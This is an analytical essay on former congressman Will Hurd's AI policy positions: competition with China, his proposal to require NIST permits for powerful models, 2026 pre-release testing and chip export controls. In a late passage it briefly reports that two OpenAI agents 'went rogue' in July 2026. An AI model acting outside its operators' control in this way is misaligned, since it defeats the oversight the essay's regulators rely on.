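# Will Hurd on AI, competition with China and national security

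## Who Will Hurd is and why he says America must lead in AI

William Hurd (born 1977) is an American politician from San Antonio, Texas, who has been a CIA officer, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, a director of the AI company OpenAI and a candidate for president. He argues that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) and also regulate the most powerful AI systems. Some American politicians treat the need to stay ahead as a reason to regulate lightly. Hurd's position was fairly close to theirs in 2018, when he wanted regulators to look to existing law before writing new rules. By 2023 he was proposing that developers obtain a government permit before releasing a powerful model. Competition with China was a concern behind both positions.

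### Career and business interests

Hurd graduated from Texas A&M University with a computer science degree in 2000 and joined the CIA the same year. He stayed until 2009, with postings in Afghanistan, Pakistan and India, then worked in consulting and cybersecurity. From January 2015 to January 2021 he represented Texas's 23rd district, which runs along the Mexican border, and for part of that time he chaired the House subcommittee on information technology. In May 2021 OpenAI announced that he was joining its board, saying it needed expertise in public policy as well as technology (OpenAI, 2021). He left in June 2023 to run for president, according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was freaked out by briefing while on OpenAI board*. The briefing was a preview of GPT-4. His campaign lasted from 22 June to 9 October 2023, and a July poll put him at 1 per cent among New Hampshire's Republican primary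 voters.

His later jobs are mostly in companies that sell technology to governments. In July 2024 he joined the board of Personal AI, whose products handle sensitive data for legal, health care and government customers (Personal AI, 2024). That October he became chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, a defence startup whose radar tracks drones, missiles and aircraft (Bloomberg Government, *CIA-Vet-Turned-Congressman Joins Lonsdale-Backed Defense Startup*, 2024). Since April 2026 he has been president of ICON Prime, a division of the construction firm ICON that offers 3D-printed buildings and construction robots to the US military and NASA. ICON (2026) reported more than $360 million in government contracts, including $263 million from the first quarter of that year. *William Hurd*, a profile by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, also lists board seats at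 the Aerospace Corporation and the Council itself, an advisory role at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, and a past board seat at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the CIA and other agencies.

Hurd stands to gain from these positions if Washington spends more on defence technology. His argument cannot have come from them, since he made it while he was still in Congress, but they are a fair reason to ask for evidence when he describes the size of the threat.

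Hurd's standing in AI policy also rests on two claims to have been first, and both need correcting. According to the 2024 version of his website, he convened "the first-ever hearing on Artificial Intelligence" in Congress on 14 February 2018. Robin Kelly of Illinois, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, told the House much the same thing in a one-minute floor speech (Kelly, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). But the Senate Commerce Committee had held a hearing on AI more than a year earlier, on 30 November 2016, with Senator Ted Cruz in the chair (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing*, 2016). In his opening remarks, Cruz warned that ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia could harm national security (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). So Hurd did not originate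 that argument in Congress either, though he did far more to develop it.

The second claim is that he secured "the enactment of America's first national strategy" for AI, which the website counts among the legislation he got signed into law. This refers to U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020), which Hurd wrote with Kelly and the House adopted on 8 December 2020. It expresses "the sense of the House" about the principles that should guide a national strategy. No president signs a resolution of this kind, and it binds nobody. Nyczepir, in *Hurd and Kelly's national AI strategy resolution passes House*, described it as nonbinding at the time and counted 78 recommended actions. The word "first" is also doubtful, because the resolution's own findings list the Obama administration's AI research plan of 2016 and the Trump administration's executive order on American leadership in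 AI. Hurd and Kelly did achieve a detailed bipartisan statement of priorities that passed without opposition.

### The argument of 2018

In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) drew lessons from the hearings their subcommittee had held since February of that year. They focused on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks such as translation or driving. They regarded general AI, which could reason its way from one task to another, as underdeveloped.

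They begin their case for US leadership with research funding. The United States spent $497 billion on research and development in 2015, more than any other country. But Chinese research funding had grown by 200 per cent since 2000, and the National Science Board, which helps to run the main US funder of basic science, expected China to overtake the United States by the end of 2018. Ian Buck, a vice-president of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips (processors that train and run AI models), told the subcommittee that other governments were raising their research budgets aggressively while "U.S. government research has been relatively flat". A witness from the chip company Intel said that federal funding was not keeping pace with funding in other industrialised countries.

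These figures are weaker evidence than Hurd and Kelly suggest. The totals cover all private and public research, yet Hurd and Kelly describe the trend as "China's rapidly growing investment in AI". The complaint about flat funding concerned only government money, and it came from two companies that had a commercial interest because they sold chips. A country can triple its research budget from a low base and still be well behind in any one field. The figures do show that China was closing in on the United States as a scientific power, which is a reasonable but indirect ground for concern about AI.

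Hurd and Kelly's most concrete worry about China pulling ahead was cybersecurity, where a lead in AI might give another state a decisive advantage. They relied on testimony from Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, and on a report OpenAI had co-written, which forecast attacks that would be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They also wrote that authoritarian governments such as China's and Russia's had paid little attention to the ethics of AI in war and would probably set no limits on its more aggressive uses, including autonomous weapons. If the United States lost its lead, they wrote, it would be harder to ensure that such weapons complied with the laws of war. They support their prediction about China and Russia with a footnote to a think tank's web page on autonomous weapons, which is weak evidence of how the two governments will behave.

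Another reason given for leading in AI is economic growth, because AI would make industry more efficient and the leading country richer. The paper's main example is a pilot project at the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, where software took over the tedious work of checking vendors' offers against existing records. The pilot is a good example of why an organisation should use AI, but it does not show that the gains go to the country with the best models, since any country that adopts them might share in the gains.

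The remedies were domestic: a steady rise in federal research spending, more public access to government data, and prize competitions like the one that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run for self-driving cars. Hurd and Kelly were cautious about regulation. Their model was the 1990s, when Washington had largely left the internet alone. When AI poses a risk, they argued, a regulator should first ask whether existing law covers it, then whether that law is adequate, and should consider changes or additions only if either answer is no. An AI system that handles medical records, for instance, may already fall under the federal health privacy law, so the regulator would then ask whether that law is still adequate. Hurd and Kelly also wanted an agreed way to measure the safety and security of AI products before any new rules were made. They looked to the National Institute of Standards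 and Technology (NIST) for this, the agency that writes US technical standards and that Hurd would later want to handle the permits he proposed.

### From research budgets to a "Cold War"

By 2020 Hurd's language had hardened. According to FedScoop's *Hurd*, he told a conference that autumn, "We need to operate as if we're behind," but added that the United States could "win this battle". He said that China's government did not care about civil liberties or privacy, and that the new tools would shape the world economy for the rest of the century. In a statement that Nyczepir quoted in December 2020, he described "a generation-defining, new cold war over global leadership of advanced technology". His presidential campaign later turned the phrase into a slogan. Will Hurd's website has a June 2023 video explaining the "New Cold War" between the two countries, and credits the campaign with strategies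 to win it.

Hurd's argument changed along with his vocabulary. In 2018 he based his case on spending trends that anyone could check. His later rule, that America should act as if it were behind, applies whether or not it is. That may be sensible advice for a country with a determined rival, but it makes his premise much harder to test by measuring the gap with China.

Hurd presents his views partly through his time in the CIA, and his website describes two lessons he took from it. On 12 October 2000, the day he set out for CIA headquarters, al-Qaeda attacked the American destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and killed 17 of its crew. The attack became his first assignment and taught him "the harsh truth that the world is dangerous". Later, he briefed members of Congress on their trips abroad and was shocked by their ignorance. He returned to this second lesson in his campaign. At Dartmouth College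 in July 2023, Valley News reported, he said that the country needed people in office who understood AI and who "understand that regulation is needed in this case".

Neither story is about China or AI. The work he describes from those years was against terrorists, Russian spies and nuclear smugglers. His experience may explain why he expects rivals to exploit any advantage they can get, but it doesn't establish whether China is racing for one.

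### Is there a race?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for nearly two decades, thinks there is no AI race. He made the case in mid-2026 in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Hurd sits on the Council's board, but Graylin was responding to the prevailing view in Washington and did not mention him.

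That view, as Graylin describes it, depends on a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of problems, as people do. In this story, the first country to build AGI uses it to improve itself, faster each time, and soon has a system that can break into any bank or power grid. Graylin doubts that progress would be so fast, because even a very clever machine would need experiments and access to the world to gain new knowledge. He also denies that China has the same goal. One or two Chinese labs may be pursuing AGI, but the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to put good-enough AI into about 70 per cent of industry within four or five years and 90 per cent within nine or ten. The lead in AI also keeps changing hands, despite American spending. By his estimate, the United States spends more than a trillion dollars a year on AI and China between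 $50 billion and $80 billion, yet their results on the standard tests differ by only 2 or 3 per cent.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Hurd's 2018 paper, which set general AI aside. Its points about hacking and weapons hold even if the AGI story is a fantasy. The criticism applies more to his later writing, which compared the dangers of unchecked AGI to those of nuclear war. Graylin's case is strongest against Hurd's argument about economic growth. If prosperity comes from using AI widely, a country could rank first in AI and still lose out to one that put slightly weaker models into every factory.

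He also dismisses as "complete BS" the claim that America cannot slow down because China won't, which he attributes to the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Chinese developers must get their models certified before release, and he says the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked more than 700 of them. Developers must also label AI-generated material and can be liable for harm. If he is right, fear of China is a poor excuse for having no rules. But he says the checks also cover a model's propaganda and messaging, and a censor's approval is not evidence that a model is safe. Some of what he counts as regulation is the disregard for civil liberties that Hurd criticized in 2020.

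Other critics accept that there is competition and ask who profits from talking about it. The New York Review of Books argued in late 2024, citing Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, that the contest with China had become "a convenient pretext" for developing AI without restraint. It was criticizing Donald Trump and two venture capitalists with billions of dollars in AI funds, not Hurd. The same dispute arose at a festival in Texas in September 2026, where Representative Jodey Arrington said regulation should err on the side of innovation. Foxhall and Dey (2026), in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, report that a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called his argument about beating China false. The charge of pretext does not fit Hurd well, because he ended up asking for more regulation, in the form of permits.

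Defenders of the race have Congress largely on their side. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found support from both parties at a June hearing for keeping the American lead. A month later Babin (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* that this lead was not guaranteed and depended on smart policy rather than government control. Hurd starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. China's own plans are a better reply to Graylin. As the U.S. House of Representatives noted in Hurd's resolution, China's 2017 strategy set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. China may have moved away from that goal in practice, but a government that announces it is competing in at least some sense.

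Graylin puts the gap at a few months, citing a large model that had just come out of a Chinese food delivery company. To him this shows that the lead is not worth what it takes to keep, while someone of Hurd's outlook would see a lead that is easy to lose. They disagree over how useful a few months' lead is. It probably matters very little in most of the economy, but it could matter a good deal in cybersecurity because, as Graylin himself notes, a newly discovered software flaw is most dangerous on the first day, before anyone has fixed it. A country whose models find such flaws months earlier has a real, if temporary, advantage, so on this point the 2018 paper holds up better than Graylin's objection to it.

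It is harder to judge whether Chinese developers care about risk. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that liability for harm pushes Chinese labs to police themselves. Liability gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show how careful they are. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. By Graylin's count, users have retrained Alibaba's Qwen into about 200,000 variants, and Alibaba's safeguards may not survive in all of them. He adds that the Chinese government at first rebuked the company DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, then changed its mind when the rest of the world responded well. None of this affects what Hurd and Kelly wrote in 2018, which was about governments and their weapons.

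The two governments have at least been talking. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026. Graylin thinks both want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and he would add hotlines so that neither side mistakes a terrorist's attack for the other's. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) said that more discussions would follow. On 21 September the Associated Press expected the two leaders to meet again that week, but thought their rivalry made common ground less likely (PBS News, *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns*, 2026). In November James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, *'Permanent,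 serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, 2026). He wanted a "permanent, serious" dialogue, which suggests that the year's talks had not yet produced one.

Hurd's idea of a Cold War allows for such a dialogue. His 2020 resolution urged the United States to engage China and Russia on shared concerns about AI safety and to set up crisis communications with them. It also recommended export controls to keep them from getting advanced chip technology.

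## His proposal to require permits for powerful AI while competing with China

Hurd called for permits for powerful AI in September 2023, as a presidential candidate, and again in January 2024, in an essay for Politico Magazine. Other writers call this licensing. He had proposed nothing similar in 2018, and he served on OpenAI's board for two years between then and his first call for permits.

### What he saw at OpenAI

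Hurd, a former intelligence officer, opens his essay *I Was on the Board of OpenAI* (2024) by recounting a preview of the model that became GPT-4. He writes that he had been "freaked out" by only one other briefing in more than two decades of national security work. He saw the model as a first step towards AGI, which he thought could help with climate change and medicine but, if unchecked, could have consequences as "impactful and irreversible" as those of nuclear war. He doesn't describe anything the model did, so readers can't assess his reasons for reacting so strongly.

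He also vouches for his fellow directors, writing that most of the board's conversations were about safety and alignment, by which he means making sure AI follows human intention. He says that at every meeting engineers could show "with mathematical certainty" what advances might come. That claim is too strong. OpenAI could by then forecast fairly well how much better a larger model would get at predicting text, but that is far from knowing what the model would be able to do.

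Helen Toner, who joined the board in the same year as Hurd, remembers it less favorably. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), she said that she and other directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter because the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not told them. Hurd was on the board at the time. Both accounts can be true, since a board can spend most of its meetings discussing safety and still hear little about what the company is doing.

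In November 2023, after Hurd had left, Toner and three other directors fired Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to quit. Hurd concluded that the governance of such a technology "can't be left to the whims of a few people". Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, went further in The Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" even with every advantage. Two of the new directors replied that a law firm's review had found no safety concern that required Altman's removal. They addressed the reasons for the firing but not the larger claim that a company under commercial pressure cannot regulate itself.

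Hurd calls the crisis a "pivotal lesson", but it did not give him the idea of permits. He had published that two months earlier.

### The campaign plan and the essay

Hurd's September 2023 campaign plan for AI, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, proposed measures on regulation, work and schooling, and national security. He wanted coding and data analysis to become standard subjects from middle school, and AI tutors for students and for adults changing careers. The national security measures covered military use of AI and limits on exporting it. No other Republican candidate had published an AI plan, and Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* called his approach hawkish and "pro-regulation".

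The regulatory measures reappear in the essay, in places word for word. Hurd begins by calling for existing law to apply to AI without exemptions. If a bank uses AI, the people who built the tool and those who deploy it would both have to obey banking laws. He wants to avoid repeating two mistakes. Courts and legislatures never treated software as a product subject to strict liability (liability without proof of negligence), and Congress excused social media from rules that bind broadcasters and newspapers. To show the cost, he writes that Americans would lose $10.5 trillion to cybercrime in 2025. That cannot be right, because it is about a third of the country's annual output. The figure usually circulates as a forecast for the whole world.

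His examples also support a stronger measure than he proposes. He asks only for an end to special treatment, but if the law is too lenient towards software, the same law will be too lenient towards AI, which is software. He would need new liability rules to fix that.

He also wants AI companies to pay the people whose work trains their models. Hurd argues that a writer who profited from his blog posts beyond what fair use allows would owe him royalties, and that the same should apply to AI. He cites Adobe and Canva as companies that already pay creators. The campaign plan would also protect a person's name, image and likeness against deepfakes.

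The third measure is a permit requirement. Hurd's plan named no agency to issue the permits, but his essay proposes that the White House define "really powerful AI" and that anyone who produces such a model be required to apply to NIST before releasing it to the public. He compares this to the permit a company needs for "a nuclear power plant or a parking lot". A reactor's review can take years, while a parking lot may need little more than an approved drawing. Hurd doesn't say which process his permit would resemble more, how long NIST could take, what requirements a model would have to meet, or whether a developer could appeal.

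President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Hurd thought the order "missed the mark" and summed it up as a request: "if you are doing something interesting in AI let Uncle Sam know". He wanted the government to be able to refuse a permit.

The permit proposal goes well beyond what he and Kelly recommended in 2018, which was that regulators look to existing law first and add rules only where it fell short. He still starts from existing law, but laws on banking or medical records apply once somebody uses AI in a bank or a hospital, whereas a permit applies to the model itself, before anyone has used it. The 2018 procedure could have led to permits if he had shown that existing law was inadequate for such models, but he doesn't make that argument. The 2018 paper had set general AI aside as underdeveloped,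 but because of GPT-4, he came to believe it was on its way. That is probably why he changed his position, though he never says so.

### Which models count as powerful

Hurd suggests that the White House focus on how autonomous a system is and what decisions it can make, especially decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or privacy. He also suggests paying attention to systems that process large amounts of personal and sensitive data, or that people could easily use for harm.

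A bank's program for refusing loans would meet several of these tests, because it decides by itself, the decision matters to the applicant, and it runs on private financial data. Yet it might be a simple statistical formula that nobody would call powerful. A newly trained language model has made no decisions about anyone and may qualify only because people could misuse it. Most of Hurd's tests concern what people do with a system, but NIST would have to apply them before release, when it could only guess at the uses. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* described the permit as covering large language models in "select fields", which is a sensible way to narrow it but is not in his plan.

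Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that defining AI may be the hardest problem in regulating it. He would avoid the problem by making rules one industry at a time. He also warned against requiring AI systems to be "explainable", because nobody can trace everything that goes into a complex model's conclusions. Hurd wants experts to be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions. If NIST made that a condition of the permit, developers would find it hard to get one for any large model.

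The problem is easier to solve for one danger at a time. An agency can give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes, and a June 2026 executive order told officials to build such a test. But the working framework that the White House based on the order that August covered models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), neither term had a clear definition.

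### How permits fit with the contest with China

Hurd writes in his campaign plan that the United States needs a strategy "to win this Cold War with China", and he includes permits in that strategy but doesn't explain how they would help the country win. Elsewhere in the plan, he writes that the victor will shape the world's markets and norms for the rest of the century, and that he wants American values to define a future shaped by AI. A plausible reading is that the leading country also sets the rules, so it should have good rules of its own to spread, but Hurd never makes this connection himself.

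The essay doesn't mention China, but Hurd writes that "bad actors, including our adversaries" are moving ahead "without ethical or human considerations", and he gives this as a reason for guardrails. Opponents of regulation cite the same fact as a reason for fewer guardrails. A permit that binds American developers doesn't restrain an adversary, so Hurd's argument needs a further step that he doesn't supply.

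In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, argued in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that managing risk is a condition of staying ahead. They say a catastrophe could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. This gives a country in a race a selfish reason to be careful, but the comparison offers less support for permits. Three Mile Island was a licensed plant, and Chernobyl was in the Soviet Union, which suggests that a disaster with a Chinese model could also cause a backlash in America, whatever American regulators had done. They don't recommend licensing, but they want more money and authority for NIST's testing centre, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

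Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants strong regulation to pace AI in democracies, combined with chip controls and tighter security at the labs to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing". Hurd's plan also includes both permits and export limits, but he does not present the export limits as a way to make the permits feasible.

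Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 March and applies to NIST for a permit. On 10 March, while the lab is still waiting for the permit, the Chinese company Moonshot publishes an open-weight model of about the same ability, which anyone can download.

As written, Hurd's rule covers Moonshot too, because he says "any entity" producing such a model must apply. But NIST can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's files, and Hurd doesn't say whether Americans could use a model that has no permit. His liability rule would work better because it holds the people who deploy a tool responsible, so an American bank that ran Moonshot's model would still be liable for any banking law it broke. But the rule would not deter a criminal who used the same model to write malicious software.

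Some of the American lab's customers will settle for the Chinese model because of the delay, but the country need not lose any research. Hurd's permit applies to public release, so his proposal would not stop the lab from training its next model in March, or the government from using the one it has already finished.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A 30-day permit review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day review between a third and a half. If every release came a month late but research continued during the reviews, the lead in publicly released models would shrink by a month in total, not by a month with each model. Permits would become a real threat to that lead if reviews dragged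 on, or if labs attempted less because they might be refused.

### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing have mostly argued against the idea rather than against Hurd, and none of the critics cited here mentions him. In June 2026, Sacks criticized officials who wanted "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. He said that with so short a lead, "every month counts". Thierer objects more generally, arguing that American technology companies came to dominate because Washington let them experiment in the 1990s without asking permission, while Europe regulated and fell behind. Hurd and Kelly had also held up that decade as a model in 2018. But Hurd found Biden's order too weak, while Thierer thought it was too strong and already treated AI as "guilty until proven innocent".

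The history is suggestive but not a close match. Early websites could not help anyone break into a power grid. Europe also differs from the United States in many ways besides regulation, so its lack of technology giants can't show how much harm requiring permits for a few very large models would do.

Permits could also protect the companies that already lead. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, looked at the same boardroom crisis as Hurd and drew the opposite lesson. She asked why politicians would do better when the best-informed people in the field can't agree about AI. She feared that a handful of companies with a head start would help to write the rules and then benefit from them. Hurd is open to this charge because, three months after leaving OpenAI's board, he proposed a policy that the company's chief executive was also calling for, as the Washington Examiner's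 *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for ‘harnessing’ AI* noted at the time.

Altman then changed his mind. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, his "number one" recommendation was a new licensing agency, according to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Two years later he told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked whether NIST should set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* speculates that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". His reversal weakens the suspicion that licensing was simply meant to benefit OpenAI. But a rule can slow a large company down and still hurt its smaller rivals more, because they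 have fewer lawyers to handle the applications.

Hurd wants NIST to issue the permits, but NIST has no power to forbid the sale of anything. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that this is NIST's strength. The agency publishes voluntary guidelines, and most of the leading developers have agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before launch. Londono thinks this makes licensing unnecessary. It also means the government already has people who know how to do the tests, which is the best argument for Hurd's choice of NIST. They could test the models while another body decided whether to grant the permits. But Congress would have to give somebody the power to refuse a permit, and Hurd's essay, which leaves the definition to the White House, doesn't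 mention legislation.

### Testing before release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement alarmed the Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI alone, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By May officials were discussing whether the government should see the most powerful models before the public did. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with the models, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order President Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

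Under the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to show their models to the government before release. The timing is close to what Hurd proposed, but he wanted to require permits. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. NIST only advises, through the commerce secretary. The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hurd's complaint that Biden merely asked companies to notify the government would apply to this order too, though his essay came more than two years earlier.

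In practice the government had more power than the order suggests. That same June, it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had improved their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, called the result "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" (quoted by SmarterX). The White House then kept the detailed framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, said that the country still lacked "a statutory, predictable process" (TechCentral.ie).

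These complaints support Hurd's proposal, though he did not make this argument himself. Without a permit law, the government may block models anyway, by improvised means and without published criteria. A company refused a permit under a proper law would at least know the reason and could go to court.

The framework also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, because it covers only closed ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill, which China doesn't care about. A former Biden adviser thought the exemption might even help Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) found that American companies that publish their weights feared the exemption could hurt them, because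 customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told the industry that they might extend the framework to open models. In 2025, they had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That is close to Hurd's rule for people who deploy AI, and it would cover Chinese models used in the United States even though a permit requirement can't reach their developers in China.

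Altman, meanwhile, moved part of the way back toward the licensing agency he once put first. In July 2026, after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026)). He put OpenAI's Astra model through the voluntary review, and told Axios for *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony. *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'* (Parks, 2026) reports that by 30 November OpenAI's leaders wanted shared safety standards and "evolving limits" on how far AI may outstrip people. But the company's president had helped fund a political group that was spending millions to elect opponents of AI restrictions, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen,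 2026).

The closest proposal to Hurd's permit is a bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. Hurd's scheme would make developers wait for government approval. A power to block could instead allow a model's release unless the government blocked it, which would take less time but leave officials to spot the danger themselves. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

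## His views on export controls

Hurd also wants to limit what American companies sell abroad, but in 2016, when he first took up export controls (limits or bans on selling sensitive goods and technology to other countries), he opposed applying them to cybersecurity software. In 2020 he backed a plan to keep advanced chip technology from China, and in 2023 he called for "strict regulations" on sensitive AI exports in his campaign plan. The first two positions are consistent, because one concerned software and the other hardware. The campaign plan is too vague to compare with either.

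### The Wassenaar dispute

The Wassenaar Arrangement, negotiated in the 1990s, is an agreement among countries (41 in 2016) on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) they will place under export controls. Each country then writes its own rules. In 2013 the members added hacking and surveillance software, hoping to keep it from authoritarian governments that spied on their own citizens. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a rule to implement the addition in May 2015. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Wassenaar* (2016), BIS received 264 public comments, overwhelmingly hostile, and withdrew the rule.

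Hurd co-chaired a hearing on the subject in January 2016 with John Ratcliffe, another Texas Republican. In an op-ed soon afterwards, they called the use of export controls for cybersecurity technology "a fundamentally flawed approach". They argued that controls work on physical goods. Weapons are finite in number, somebody has to manufacture, store and ship them, and officials can identify them at the border. But a hacking tool may be a few lines of code on a sheet of paper that anyone can scan and email.

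They also worried about delay. An engineer who found a serious flaw might need a licence before emailing the details to a colleague abroad, or to one down the hall who wasn't a US citizen. The licence could take months, while attackers changed tactics daily or hourly. The controls also wouldn't keep spyware from oppressive governments, since China, Iran, India and Brazil were outside the agreement and could make and sell it themselves.

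Administration officials conceded much of this. Ann Ganzer of the State Department told the hearing that, knowing what she now knew, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). EFF, a digital-rights group, reported that everyone present agreed the proposed rule needed revision. By the end of February the Obama administration had decided to renegotiate. Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, welcomed the decision on the House floor, saying that the aim had been good but the wording too broad.

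Hurd and Ratcliffe went further and wanted no export controls on cybersecurity tools. Their examples don't support so strong a conclusion, because a rule could let defenders share information about flaws freely and still stop a company from selling finished spyware to a dictator.

### What the 2020 paper would control

Hurd's case for controls on hardware comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a June 2020 paper by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the two organizations worked in consultation with Hurd and Robin Kelly and wanted to build on the pair's 2018 paper. The 2020 paper is good evidence of what Hurd supported, though the wording is not his.

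The two organisations began by saying that the best AI chips could be more than 10,000 times faster and more efficient than older, general-purpose ones. Developing the most advanced AI systems could cost tens of millions of dollars even with those chips, so it was not feasible without them. Only a few companies, in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, could make them. China was spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up, partly to get around existing export controls, but it could not build the specialised chipmaking equipment it needed, most of which came from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

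They recommended fairly mild export controls on chips and strict ones on chipmaking equipment. The United States would ask its allies, especially Taiwan and South Korea, to match its existing controls on chip sales to Chinese and Russian military users. It would also work with Japan and the Netherlands so that all three countries refused export licences for chipmaking equipment unless there was a strong reason to grant one.

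The Wassenaar Arrangement already listed lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, for export control if they could produce features of 45 nanometres or less. Smaller features generally make chips faster and more efficient. But officials had approved most licence applications, and China could make 14-nanometre chips. If governments applied the limit consistently, China would have to train and run AI on 65-nanometre chips. The two organisations expected this to cost 25 times more than using the best 5-nanometre chips.

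They recommended no new controls on investment. They regarded the law Congress passed in 2018 to strengthen the government's reviews of foreign investment as significant progress.

Under these recommendations, a Chinese company with no military ties could keep buying the best AI chips, and the two organisations expected it to. They argued that if China could not get the equipment, chip production would move to other countries, which would "sell their chips to Chinese customers", so equipment makers would not necessarily lose revenue. That is optimistic, because factories elsewhere would have to expand by as much as China's shrank. But it shows that the strategy was to let China keep buying advanced chips without learning to make them.

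According to CSET's summary of a Wired article, Hurd and Kelly "want to cut off China's access" to AI chips. This goes further than the paper they had helped to shape, so either they wanted more than it recommended or the article simplified their view. The paper's recommendations are the better guide because they specify the users and machines concerned.

### Why the controls should be "carefully targeted"

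The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET wanted controls that were "carefully targeted and strictly enforced". They didn't explain why the controls should be carefully targeted, but the rest of their argument suggests two reasons. One is that controls are most useful where a few friendly countries make something that China can't. The other is that controls can backfire, which the two organisations half admitted when they attributed part of China's spending on chip factories to earlier controls. They proposed to deal with that problem by controlling equipment, because the spending would achieve much less if China could not buy chipmaking machines.

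This approach also avoids the objections Hurd raised in 2016. Chips and lithography machines are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so officials have some chance of tracking them. The main suppliers were American allies, whereas anyone with a computer could write spyware. Controlling these goods would not slow the response to a cyberattack, which can require sending software abroad overnight.

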